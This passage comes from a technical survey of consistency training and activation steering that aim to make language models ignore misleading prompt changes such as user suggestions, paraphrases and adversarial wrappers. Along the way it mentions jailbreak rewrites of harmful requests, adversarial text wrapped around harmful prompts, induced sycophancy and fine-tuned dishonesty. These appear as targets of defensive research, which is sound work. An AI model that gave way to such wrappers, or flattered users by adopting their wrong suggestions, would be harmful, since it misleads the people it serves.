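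In the distress tests, the user rejected every answer for 20 turns, and a judge model rated how distressed the replies sounded. The internal methods failed here partly because most of the compared tokens had no counterpart in the reference prompt, which contained only the original question. The compared text had a median length of 612 tokens and included the model's last reply and the user's rejection. BCT also gave the model more to learn from, because its targets were calm replies, some of which another model had rewritten to adjust the tone. Matching hidden states did not cause all of the increase in distress, since ordinary fine-tuning without any consistency loss raised the distress rate on general requests from 62% to 78%.

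Gautam and colleagues recommend internal targets when added text causes the failure and every token has a counterpart, and BCT when the failure develops over a reply or a conversation. This advice fits the prefill and distress results. It fits the persona results less well, because BCT did best there even though added text caused the failure.

### Paraphrases have no matching tokens

All three internal losses depend on pairing tokens, but the words that a paraphrase replaces have no obvious counterpart. In "What color is this object?" and "Which color does the object have?", counting back from the question mark pairs "object" with "have" and "this" with "object". Pairing identical words doesn't fully solve the problem either. "Spain" is the last word of "Which team beat Spain?" and the first word of "Spain lost to which team?", so the model has earlier context for it only in the first question.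 The hidden states at "Spain" can't match unless the model discards that context or predicts what comes next in the second question.

Some paraphrases don't have this problem because the changed words come early. If a developer rewords a multiple-choice question but keeps the options after it, or rewords an instruction that precedes a long document, the two prompts share a long ending and ACT applies without modification. A reworded open question with no shared text after it needs another approach.

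The simplest method is to match hidden states only at the last tokens before the reply, which the chat format makes identical in every prompt. A match in the final layer guarantees the same probabilities only for the first token of the answer, which may be enough if the answer is one letter. In a longer answer, later tokens also attend to the words of the question, whose states remain unmatched.

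Shah and colleagues' jailbreak experiment is the closest available test of this approach. Each harmful request and its rewrite ended in different wording, so the loss covered only about six tokens of chat formatting. The low attack rates show that matching so few tokens can change behaviour substantially. However, the target was always a refusal, so the six tokens only had to encode the decision to refuse. Ordinary questions would be a much harder test because the tokens would have to reflect a different answer each time.

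There is some evidence that last-token states contain the relevant information. Hejabi and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained classifiers on the last-token states of two paraphrases to predict whether the model's answers would agree. The researchers then used the most accurate classifiers to choose which parts of the model to adjust.

Pooling replaces the token states with their average, which works for prompts of any length. But very different sets of states can have the same average. For example, two tokens with states (0, 2) and (2, 0) average to (1, 1), as do two tokens that are both (1, 1). A model could therefore reach a loss of zero without making any token's state match. The model also never uses this average to produce its answer, so matching it doesn't guarantee anything about the output.

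With learned alignment, each token's state is compared with a weighted mixture of the other prompt's states:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big\lVert h_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\,h'_j \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ can pair "object" with "object" wherever it appears. However, training them together with the model can lower the loss by matching a state to a mixture of states from unrelated words. For example, a state of (1, 1) is exactly half of (0, 2) plus half of (2, 0), even if those two states come from words unrelated to the first. Taking the weights from a separate, frozen word-alignment model would be safer, but "Spain" would still have different preceding text in the two questions.

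One could also learn a single transformation that converts the hidden states under one prompt into those under another. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fitted such transformations in a text model and a vision-language model, using a paraphrase of the target prompt, then tested them against the states under the original wording. The transformations remained largely accurate in most layers. This suggests that paraphrases of an instruction already affect the hidden states in similar ways, so training might have relatively little to correct. The study used only three paraphrases per model and did not train the models to be more consistent.

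A contrastive loss, like the one described earlier, needs a single vector per prompt, which can be the last token's state or a pooled average. It protects most directly against erasing distinctions between prompts, if the developer chooses the negatives carefully.

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) tested whether adding a consistency loss to contrastive training improves a small sentence classifier. The variants came from swapping, deleting and repeating words. The added loss penalised differences in predictions, not in hidden states. It changed accuracy from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within noise, and made training 3.4 times slower. Contrastive training may already do what the added loss was meant to do, but the variants were crude and the classifier didn't generate text, so the result may not apply to generative models.

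No published experiment seems to have trained a generative language model on ordinary paraphrases with pooled, aligned or contrastive hidden-state losses. BCT is therefore the safer starting point for open-ended questions, since it needs no alignment. A developer could reasonably try ACT as well where prompts share a long ending.

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) avoids aligning tokens between prompts in another way. It adds a learned disturbance to the model's internal representation of the first prompt instead of writing a second one, so every token keeps its place. An inner training loop searches for a disturbance that acts like a difficult paraphrase, with a constraint meant to preserve the meaning. An outer loop then trains the model to respond well despite the disturbance. On a benchmark of paraphrased instructions, this raised the win rate under the worst wording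 by a modest 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. People can't read a disturbance to check what it means, so the method relies on the constraint to keep the disturbed representation equivalent to the original.

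## Steering a prompt toward the reference prompt's hidden state

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. A developer can use it instead of training the model with ACT.

### Overwriting, adding and mapping

The most direct intervention is to overwrite the variant's state by activation patching:

$$h_{\ell,t}(x') \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x)$$

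The later layers then run as usual. At inference time, the developer must have the reference prompt $x$, run the model on it, and know which tokens in the two prompts correspond.

A second option is to add a fixed vector $v$, the average difference over $N$ pairs of training prompts:

$$h_{\ell,t}(x') \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x') + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i) - h_\ell(x'_i)\big)$$

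The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The developer no longer needs the reference prompt for a new question, but must know that the new prompt contains the kind of change that $v$ corrects.

A learned map is more flexible because the correction can depend on the hidden state. With states written as rows, an affine map is

$$h \leftarrow b + (h - a)M$$

where $a$ is the average state of the training variants, $b$ is the average state of their reference prompts, and $M$ is a matrix fitted to the pairs. If $M$ changes nothing, the map just adds $b - a$, which is the average difference again.

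### Patching away a user's suggestion

Before training any model with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested patching on Gemma 2 2B, using MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They left-padded the prompts to the same length and overwrote the states of the prompt tokens, but not the answer tokens.

| Layers overwritten | Model avoided the suggested answer |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
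| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| All | 86% |

The 86% is probably close to the maximum. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of the plain questions right. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it picks each one 13% of the time without a suggestion, so running the reference prompt itself would give about 87%. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the suggestion while it writes its answer, and this estimate suggests that factual errors are the cause.

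Overwriting one layer works less well because the layers below it still contain the suggestion, and each new token of the answer attends to those unpatched states.

ACT, the trained counterpart, achieved only about 40% of the gain from patching every layer, perhaps because the patch covered all the prompt's tokens rather than just the final ones.

### Why a late overwrite must reduce the gap

Liu and Chu overwrote the hidden state at a single layer and compared the steered run with an ordinary run on the other wording. They measured the gap between the two log probabilities of the correct answer. These are the averages for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge:

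| Depth of the overwritten layer | Gap | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| No overwriting | 2.49 | 100% |
| One quarter | 1.66 | 67% |
| One half | 1.06 | 43% |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 29% |

The correct answer is 12 times as probable under one wording as under the other when the gap is 2.49, and about twice as probable when the gap is 0.73. The gap also shrank with depth in the other ten models and on the other three benchmarks.

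Liu and Chu conclude that the distance between hidden states, which also appears in their bound, causes prompt sensitivity. But part of the fall in the gap follows from the intervention itself. They presumably overwrote only the last token's state, since overwriting every token's state would have closed the gap completely. After the overwrite, the last token has the same state in both runs, so the runs can diverge again only through what attention brings in from earlier tokens. A later overwrite leaves fewer layers in which that can happen. An overwrite after the final layer leaves none, so the gap is zero for any two prompts, even unrelated ones.

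As a rough benchmark, if every layer contributed equally to the gap, overwriting at the three depths would leave 75%, 50% and 25% of it. The measured shares of 67%, 43% and 29% are close to that, so the steady decline is weak evidence for anything specific to rewording. Repeating the test with pairs of unrelated questions would show how much of the decline occurs with any pair of prompts.

Overwriting the last token's hidden state at three quarters of the model's depth still leaves the two runs 0.73 apart because of the earlier tokens. Correcting only the last token at one layer is therefore unlikely to make a model fully consistent.

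### Why not just run the reference prompt?

Anyone who can compute the reference state already has the reference prompt and could use the model's answer to it. Patching takes two runs and at best gives the same answer. Patching is useful mainly for research, because it shows how much of a cue's effect passes through a given layer and how much ACT could achieve if its loss fell to zero. Irpan and colleagues used it this way and described unwrapping arbitrary harmful prompts as impractical.

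A vector or map avoids this objection if it works on prompts that have no available reference version. A developer could add opinions to 1,000 plain questions, learn the correction from the resulting pairs, and apply it to real messages that contain opinions. If the developer controls the wording, as with a fixed template, switching to the better template is easier.

A single vector can remove only what the training differences have in common. Suppose the corrections for three questions are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Adding their average, (2, 0), fully corrects the hidden state for the third question but leaves the other two off by 1.

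Pairs of ordinary paraphrases may have no common difference to remove. If neither wording is systematically more formal, longer or otherwise different, the choice of reference is arbitrary. Swapping the two reverses the sign of the difference, so the average over many pairs tends toward zero. Opinions pose a similar problem, since "I think it's A" and "I think it's B" presumably push the model toward different letters. An average over both may capture the presence of an opinion but not which answer it favours.

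The correction can also do harm when it isn't needed. A plain question already has the reference hidden state, so adding $v$ moves the state away from the reference. The developer therefore needs either a detector for the unwanted change or a map that leaves the hidden states of plain questions unchanged. Training a map on plain questions too, with their own states as targets, encourages this, but a constant vector can't learn it because it shifts every state by the same amount.

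### Do learned maps carry over to new wordings?

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* compares five kinds of map between the last-token states under two prompts. They range from adding a vector, through rotation and scaling, to affine maps and a small neural network. The paper fits each map on four fifths of the texts or images and tests it on the rest. Most of the prompt pairs ask different questions about the same input, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?"

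Adding a vector explained the largest share of the change in hidden states. But when the researchers inserted the mapped states into the model, the more flexible maps brought its answers closer to those for the second prompt. One example shows why. The researchers showed LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model, a photograph and asked it for the capital of France. They then steered it toward the question "How many people are in this image?" Without steering, it answered "Paris". With the average vector, it answered "two" for nearly every photograph in the printed examples. With an affine map, its count matched the result of direct patching for five of seven photographs. The average vector was the same for every photograph, so adding it could make the model answer with a count but couldn't adjust that count to the photograph.

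These maps therefore work on new inputs. The evidence on new wordings is weaker than it looks. As described earlier, maps fitted with a paraphrase of the second prompt remained largely accurate for the original wording. The measure was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert X^B - f(X^A)\rVert^2}{\lVert X^B - X^A\rVert^2}$$

where $X^A$ and $X^B$ contain the states under the two prompts and $f$ is the map. The denominator is the distance between two different tasks, which may be far larger than the distance between two wordings of one task. If the squared distances are 100 and 5, a map that lands exactly on the paraphrase's states scores 0.95 without correcting any of the difference in wording. The result suggests that rewording matters little compared with changing the task, but not that a map can remove its effect.

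Changing the type of text also reduced accuracy. In Llama 3 8B, a map fitted on emotional stories was clearly less accurate on passages written in different styles, while a map fitted on those passages transferred better to the stories.

The way the researchers fitted their affine maps creates another risk. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so $M$ has nearly 17 million entries, and they fitted it on about 1,500 stories at a time. To make this possible, they used ridge regression, which penalises large entries. As a result, $M$ is zero along any direction in which the training states don't vary. If a new question has a feature that none of the training texts had, the map erases it from the hidden state. A safer version learns only the correction:

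$$h \leftarrow h + (b - a) + (h - a)N$$

With the same penalty on $N$, unfamiliar features pass through unchanged.

### Correcting some tokens more than others

A constant vector applies the same correction to every token, but a change in the prompt doesn't affect every token equally. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this by running a model on the same answer after two prompts, one plain and one with an added instruction, for example to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They therefore let the strength of the correction depend on the token's own state:

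$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\; h_i \cdot w + c)$$

The vector $z$ sets the direction in which tokens move, and the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ determine how strongly each token moves. A token with $\lambda = 0$ is unchanged. In the version below, $z$, $w$ and $c$ were trained to reproduce the hidden states that the instruction had caused.

They tested the method on questions that were not in the training data, and language-model judges rated how strongly each answer showed a trait and how coherent it was. The table gives the average trait score out of 100 for three traits, with the strength set so that answers were as coherent as those to the written instruction:

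| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average states, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vector, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

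The simple difference between averages did worst on all three models. Token-specific strength helped considerably when steering one layer, but steering all layers helped more and made the choice between constant and token-specific strength matter less. This fits the patching results, where one layer was also not enough.

Heyman and Vandeputte also compared several instructions that asked for the same trait. In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onward, their all-layer method reproduced the hidden states under one instruction more closely than another instruction for the same trait did. The error of a learned correction can therefore be smaller than the usual difference between two wordings. Their method reproduces the effect of adding an instruction, and they did not test whether it can remove the effect of a paraphrase or an unwanted opinion.

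One direction may also be too few. The training loss barely improved for several types of instruction about answer format, which suggests that those instructions change the hidden states along more than one direction.

### Steering along stable reasoning directions

*Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (Malarkkan, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses several directions at once to steer models that reason by feeding hidden states back into themselves instead of writing out intermediate steps. Earlier methods steer this reasoning with two saved versions of the model, one from late in training and a weaker one from earlier. Both process the current state, and the difference between their outputs, $d = h^{\text{good}} - h^{\text{bad}}$, serves as the correction. Malarkkan and colleagues found that these corrections can make the model follow different reasoning paths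 for paraphrases of the same problem.

Their method, Trajectory-Invariant Latent Refinement (TILR), first collects such differences from 200 unlabelled problems. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of their squared length. At inference time, a projection $\Pi$ keeps only the part of $d$ that lies along those directions, and a gate reduces the correction further if that part is small:

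$$h \leftarrow \tilde h + \eta\,\Pi d, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert \Pi d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}, \qquad \eta = \min(\eta_{\text{base}}\,\gamma^2,\, 1)$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the state before the correction. For example, suppose $d$ is (3, 4), the first coordinate is the only stable direction, and $\eta_{\text{base}}$ is 1. Then $\Pi d$ is (3, 0), $\gamma$ is 0.6 and $\eta$ is 0.36, so the method adds (1.08, 0) instead of (3, 4).

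Malarkkan and colleagues report that, compared with earlier steering methods, TILR raised agreement between answers to paraphrased problems by 11.4% and reduced the variance of the reasoning paths by about 30%. These figures don't show that a steered model is more consistent than an unsteered one. The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The decomposition favours directions in which the differences are large, even if they are inconsistent. For example, it would rank a direction highly if half the differences were +10 and half were −10, although the average difference would be zero.

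TILR doesn't solve the problem of the missing reference prompt either. Its two model versions read the same input, so $d$ is always available. If $d$ were instead the difference between a reference prompt and its variant, computing it would again require the reference prompt. A developer could instead find the directions along which paraphrases differ and remove them:

$$h \leftarrow h - \Pi(h - a)$$

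where $a$ is now an average state over many prompts. This needs no reference prompt, and it works even when the differences average to zero. However, it also removes any useful information that lies along those directions. TILR's subspaces covered between 38 and 171 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and deleting as much as a fifth of the dimensions would probably damage the answers.

### Choosing the position, layer and strength

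How well steering works can depend heavily on where a developer reads the hidden states. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from different texts and positions and applied them all in the same way. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for a behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with only 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour. The last token before the reply is therefore a sensible place to start.

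Ye and colleagues also subtracted the hidden state of a matched prompt that had the same final question and the same opening of the reply, but did not request the behaviour. With averaged vectors, this gave a success rate of 86% on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 60% for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples. It also helped on the other two models. A wrapped prompt and its reference prompt form the same kind of matched pair if the added text comes first.

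The best layer to steer depends on the model, so developers usually have to search for it. After an early correction, later layers can reintroduce the effect of the unwanted wording from other tokens, while a late correction leaves little computation for the corrected state to influence. Steering all layers avoids having to choose one, but the developer then has to fit the corrections jointly because each one changes the input to the next.

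For an average difference vector, $\alpha = 1$ is the natural starting point because it moves the average variant state exactly onto the average reference state. A larger value may have more effect on the answer but overshoots the target. Heyman and Vandeputte found that their single-layer methods moved the hidden states at the steered layer further from the target, although later layers partly corrected this.

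Steering can also make answers less coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte trained two versions of their all-layer method on Gemma 2 9B to make answers follow format instructions. Answers followed the instructions about equally often with both versions (71.9% and 71.3%). Coherence fell from 96.6 to 82.3 with the version trained only to make the desired answers more probable, but only to 95.1 with the version trained to match hidden states. On the other three models, however, matching hidden states made the method less accurate.

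A developer should choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and report results on another. Ye and colleagues warn that their main scores are the best from a grid of settings and may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. As in training, agreement between variants can't be the only criterion. The tuning set should also include plain reference prompts, to check that the steered model still answers them as it did before steering.

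## Whether training on outputs brings hidden states together

BCT never compares hidden states. The states might still become more alike as a side effect of training, in which case a separate loss on them would add little. But this isn't guaranteed, because very different states can produce the same output.

### Distant states with the same output

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and the output vectors for the answers A and B are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each answer's score is the dot product of its output vector with the final state. The states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) both give A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so A has a probability of 73% in both cases. The states are still 10 apart because they differ in the third number, which affects neither score.

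Nearby states can also give different answers. With the same output vectors, the state (1.1, 1, 5) makes A slightly more probable than B, and (1, 1.1, 5) does the reverse, although they are only 0.14 apart. The paired states in both examples have the same length, so dividing each state by its length wouldn't change the comparison.

In a real model, hidden states can differ in this way along many more directions. Each hidden state in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 numbers, and the output vectors for four answer letters span at most four directions. The final state can therefore move in at least 2,556 directions without changing which letter is most probable. Matching the probability of every token in the vocabulary would constrain the final state far more tightly, but not the states in earlier layers.

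*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a case where a model's internal readouts were similar for two prompts but its answers differed. Asked to count a token that appeared 10 times, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 to the original instruction and 10 to a rewording. Applying the model's output matrix to the hidden state entering a late layer, a technique called the logit lens, gave 10 as the top digit for both wordings. The two states must have differed in ways that this digit didn't show, so comparing decoded predictions can't replace comparing the states.

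The size of an internal change can also predict behavior poorly. Gautam and colleagues put up to 200 harmful requests inside adversarial text and ran them on three open models. The added text changed the vectors that attention uses by nearly the same amount whether a model complied or refused.

### What happened to each loss during training

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on Gemma 3 4B, where the two methods had reduced sycophancy about equally. They tracked the distance between hidden states during BCT, and BCT's cross-entropy loss during ACT. BCT increased the distance, and ACT did not meaningfully reduce the loss. They conclude that the two methods change the model in different ways.

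This is good evidence that BCT doesn't reproduce the original reference states, but weaker evidence that the trained model's own states for the two prompts moved apart. The ACT loss compares the trained model's state for the wrapped prompt with the *original* model's state for the reference prompt, and fine-tuning can shift the states for both prompts. Suppose a state is a single number, initially 0 for the reference prompt and 2 for the wrapped one. If training moves them to 5 and 6, the wrapped prompt's distance from the original reference state rises from 2 to 6, while the gap between the two prompts falls from 2 to 1. Irpan and colleagues appear to have plotted the distance from the original reference state, but only the gap between the two prompts in the trained model shows whether their states converged.

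The cross-entropy may also have stayed flat during ACT for a reason that doesn't involve separate mechanisms. The loss is averaged over every token of the saved answer, including its phrasing and any reasoning, so a large change in the final choice would barely show in the curve. If ACT raised the probability of the right letter from 0.2 to 0.95 in a 100-token answer and changed nothing else, the average loss would fall by less than 0.02.

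Gautam and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model with four methods, calculating all four losses at every step. The three internal methods (ACT, MLPCT and AttCT) lowered one another's losses. BCT mainly lowered its own loss, which the internal methods lowered by less. A second training run of each method gave similar curves. The reference states again came from the original model, so the same doubt about a shared shift applies.

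### Where training moved the hidden states

Gautam and colleagues then looked inside the trained versions of Gemma 3 4B. They used 300 MMLU questions, with and without a user's wrong suggestion, and recorded states at the last token before the answer. For each method $m$ and each component $c$ of the model, they calculated the average shift from the original model on identical prompts:

$$\Delta_c^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_c^{(m)}(x) - h_c^{\text{original}}(x)\big]$$

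These directions were compared with two controls, a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions without a consistency loss and a random vector of the same length as the real shifts.

ACT, MLPCT and AttCT moved the hidden states in similar directions. At layer 13, the average cosine between their shifts was about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the feed-forward output. The cosine between BCT's shift and theirs was near zero at this layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 in the feed-forward output at layer 28. The shifts from the three internal methods were much less similar to the shift from ordinary fine-tuning than to one another, and they were unrelated to the random vector.

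Adding one internal method's direction to the original model also reproduced much of the change that the others caused further along. Neither control did, so this is the best evidence that the three methods make related corrections.

The evidence that BCT works differently is less convincing, because BCT barely changed this model's sycophancy. The three methods with a shared direction are the ones that worked, so any successful correction might share it. Repeating the analysis on a model where BCT succeeds, as it did for Irpan and colleagues, would distinguish between the two explanations.

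Gautam and colleagues also report that all four methods act through the residual stream. They added each method's direction at one layer, recorded the change it caused in the stream, and subtracted that change at a later layer. This removed nearly all of the effect on the answer. But layers pass information forward only through the residual stream. Removing the entire change should therefore cancel the effect of any added vector, so the result provides little information about consistency training.

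They also used activation patching on questions where the original model followed the wrong suggestion and the ACT-trained model answered correctly. They replaced one hidden state at layer 26 of the original model with the corresponding state from the ACT-trained model. The original model then answered 78% of these questions correctly.

As in Liu and Chu's overwriting experiment, patching at a later layer transfers more of the answer, regardless of where the answer came from. Most of the recovery came from layers 22 to 32, near the end of the network. The 78% recovery at layer 26 shows that the state there already contains most of the corrected answer, but not that training acted at that layer. States from the BCT-trained model produced only marginal gains, which is unsurprising if training had hardly changed that model's answers.

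Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a complete causal mechanism or show that the pattern holds for other threats and model families. The analysis also does not measure whether the hidden states for two prompts ended up closer together, only how far training moved each state from its value in the original model.

### What is known about rewording

These training results all concern cues and adversarial wrappers. For reworded templates, the most direct evidence comes from Hejabi and colleagues, and it suggests that, in contrast, training on outputs does bring hidden states together. Their Flip-Flop Consistency method trains only on outputs. They compared final-layer states just before the answer, using cosine similarity between every pair of templates for the same question. Training raised the average similarity on 10 of 11 datasets, with a mean gain of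 0.040 over all 11. The exception was a small language-inference dataset, where it fell by 0.021.

On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, training brought the hidden states of questions with the same label closer together without collapsing the two label groups into one. The average distance from a question to the center of its own label group fell from 0.022 to 0.018, while the cosine distance between the average states for the two labels rose from 0.028 to 0.032.

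The final-layer states did converge, but convergence is most likely at that layer. Its state directly determines the next token, so training the outputs to agree tends to make the states agree too. States for different questions with the same label also became more alike, which suggests that part of the change reflects the shared answer rather than the shared meaning of two templates. Hejabi and colleagues don't report a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning or the similarity between states for unrelated questions, so it's hard to tell whether a gain of 0.040 is large.

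### How much paraphrases converge without this training

Models may already bring paraphrases together before any consistency training. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from older encoders such as BERT to Mistral-7B. For each model, they calculated the distance between every pair of sentences and ranked the distances. The correlation between two models' rankings is their alignment, and it is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order. They then changed the sentences given to one model and kept the originals for the other, using 750 sentences:

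| Text given to the second model | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| The original sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Only the content words and negations, in random order | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing sentences hardly reduced alignment, while scrambling them halved it. In the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned better than paraphrases, but paraphrases overtook them within the early layers. This suggests that the models first represent which words are present and later more of what those words mean together.

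These figures are a useful baseline for paraphrase and scrambling, but they compare different models and leave out the distance between a sentence and its own paraphrase. A value of 0.44 therefore doesn't show how close two wordings are within one model, or how much closer training could bring them.

High alignment also doesn't guarantee that a representation captures every important difference. Swapping roles, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely changed alignment. Changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" had a much larger effect, and alignment on such pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.18.

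The study of DeepSeek-V3 by Acevedo and colleagues provides a more relevant baseline within one model. Their similarity score was 0 at every layer for randomly paired sentences, so the high scores for paraphrases in the central layers do not just reflect a general similarity between all states. They also compared sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". When they joined the states of the last six tokens, the similarity of these pairs stayed above 0.7 in every layer. A model can therefore represent two paraphrases similarly and still encode the grammatical structure of each.

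### A test for paraphrases

A test of whether output training brings paraphrases together should start with a model whose answers it actually makes more consistent on new wordings. Otherwise, the comparison would have the same weakness as Gautam and colleagues' BCT results. The developer would need four versions of the model:

- the original
- one trained with BCT to give the reference answer to every paraphrase
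- one fine-tuned for equally long on the same answers, but only with the reference wording
- one trained directly to match hidden states

The reference-only version shows how much convergence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, and the version trained on hidden states shows how much is achievable. Training on hidden states has some precedent. Hejabi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan and colleagues (2024) used a contrastive loss to bring the hidden states of paraphrased instructions together. Accuracy on reworded instructions was on average 2.5% higher than with continued instruction tuning.

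The test questions and their paraphrases should be absent from training. To interpret the distances, the developer needs several kinds of pairs:

| Pair | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two wordings of one question | The convergence of interest |
| Unrelated questions with different answers, in the same template | The scale of an ordinary difference |
| Unrelated questions with the same answer | How much similarity comes from the answer alone |
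| "Which team beat Spain?" and "Which team did Spain beat?" | Whether the model still separates similar wordings with different meanings |

At each layer $\ell$, the main score is

$$C_\ell = \frac{\text{average distance between paraphrases}}{\text{average distance between unrelated questions with different answers}}$$

Both distances must come from the same version of the model, which avoids the problem of a shared shift. If $C_\ell$ is 0.40 in the original model, 0.35 after reference-only training and 0.20 after BCT (invented numbers), training on the paraphrases accounts for a drop of 0.15. If unrelated questions with the same answer move together just as much, the drop probably reflects the shared answer. The unrelated distances also need to be reported separately to reveal the uniform shrinking described earlier.

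The developer should measure every layer, both at the last prompt token and averaged over the question's tokens, because the final layer alone would miss most of the computation. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used the logit lens on cases where a paraphrase turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The preference for the correct answer differed little between the wordings in early and middle layers, but much more in late ones. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* found that maps fitted on paraphrases failed to carry over in the text model, mainly in its earliest layers. In the vision-language model, the maps carried over well only in deeper layers. The layer where wording matters most may therefore depend on the model and the task.

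Linear probes can then test whether the hidden states still encode the wording, for example whether a question is active or passive. The developer should train a new probe for each version of the model and each layer, because an old probe could fail just because the states have moved. If the new probe still works after BCT, the model has learned to give the same answer even though its states still differ with the wording.

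Probes need testing on new questions and new paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained probes to detect dishonesty that fine-tuning had introduced. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the probes scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. A probe meant to detect meaning or behavior can thus depend almost entirely on wording.

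Even clear convergence wouldn't show that it *causes* the more consistent answers. Activation patching could test this with paraphrases $x'$ that the original model answers wrongly, although it answers the reference prompt $x$ correctly. Let $t$ be the move that would reach the reference state, and $s$ the move that training actually made:

$$t = h_{\text{original}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x'), \qquad s = h_{\text{trained}}(x') - h_{\text{original}}(x')$$

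The developer splits $s$ into the part along $t$ and the remainder:

$$s_{\text{toward}} = \frac{s\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = s - s_{\text{toward}}$$

If $t$ is (4, 0) and $s$ is (3, 4), then $s_{\text{toward}}$ is (3, 0), which covers three quarters of the gap, and $s_{\text{other}}$ is (0, 4). Because of $s_{\text{other}}$, the distance to the reference state rises from 4 to 4.12, so measuring only distance would miss the movement toward the reference.

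The developer adds each part separately to the original model's state, with random vectors of the same lengths as controls, and checks how often the answer becomes correct. If $s_{\text{toward}}$ corrects most of the answers and $s_{\text{other}}$ corrects few, output training works largely by moving paraphrases toward the reference state. The opposite result would mean that it works largely through other changes to the state. The comparison is more informative at middle layers, because a patch near the output can transfer the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

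## Testing whether the model still responds to differences that matter

A model that answers "75" to every question about trains is consistent across rewordings of the earlier speed question, but gives the wrong answer when the train takes 3 hours instead of 2. Invariance tests can't detect this failure, because all their variants have the same answer. A developer also needs prompts that look almost identical to the reference prompt but have a different answer. The aim is selectivity, which means resisting misleading changes while still responding to informative ones.

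### Pairing each harmless change with one that matters

In the speed question, a train covers 150 kilometres in 2 hours. Each row below changes one part of the prompt in two ways:

| Part | Harmless change (answer still 75) | Change that matters | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "2 hours" becomes "two hours" | "2 hours" becomes "3 hours" | 50 |
| Unit | "Kilometres per hour" becomes "km/h" | It becomes "metres per second" | 20.8 |
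| Negation | "Covers" becomes "travels" | "Covers" becomes "does not cover" | Impossible to calculate |
| Constraint | "Reply with the number only" becomes "Give only the number" | It becomes "Reply with the number in words" | Seventy-five |
| User's remark | "I think it's 80" | "Correction: the journey took 3 hours" | 50 |

The two changes in each row should affect the same part of the prompt. A model trained on opinions that come before the question may learn to ignore any text in that position, and a test that puts every correction at the end would miss this.

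A pair counts as passed only if both answers are right, so the model that always says "75" scores 100% on the harmless changes and 0% on the pairs. The developer can restrict the comparison to pairs that the original model passed, so that lost sensitivity isn't confused with an ability the model never had. If the original model passed 160 of 200 pairs and the trained model passes 120 of those 160, the trained model fails a quarter of the pairs that the original got right. Running the same test on the earlier control, a model fine-tuned without the variants, helps show whether fine-tuning alone caused the loss.

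Answer probabilities can show that a model has become less sensitive to a difference before its answers change. Suppose that after the change to 3 hours, the original model gives "50" a probability of 0.9 and "75" a probability of 0.05, while the trained model gives them 0.5 and 0.45 (invented numbers). Both models answer correctly, but the log odds of "50" over "75" have fallen from 2.9 to 0.1.

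### Testing for collapse

The crudest collapse is visible in the outputs. Gupta and colleagues excluded any model that answered with the same letter on at least 95% of the validation questions. They needed this rule for rate matching (RMCT), a reinforcement-learning method, because a model that always answers D gives the cued letter equally often with and without the cue. On Gemma, training collapsed at five of the seven learning rates they tried. On Llama, a high learning rate instead made the model's answers unreadable, which this rule can't detect.

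Hidden states can lose information while the outputs still vary. One test takes the last-token states $h_i$ of $N$ different questions in the same template and calculates two numbers at each layer:

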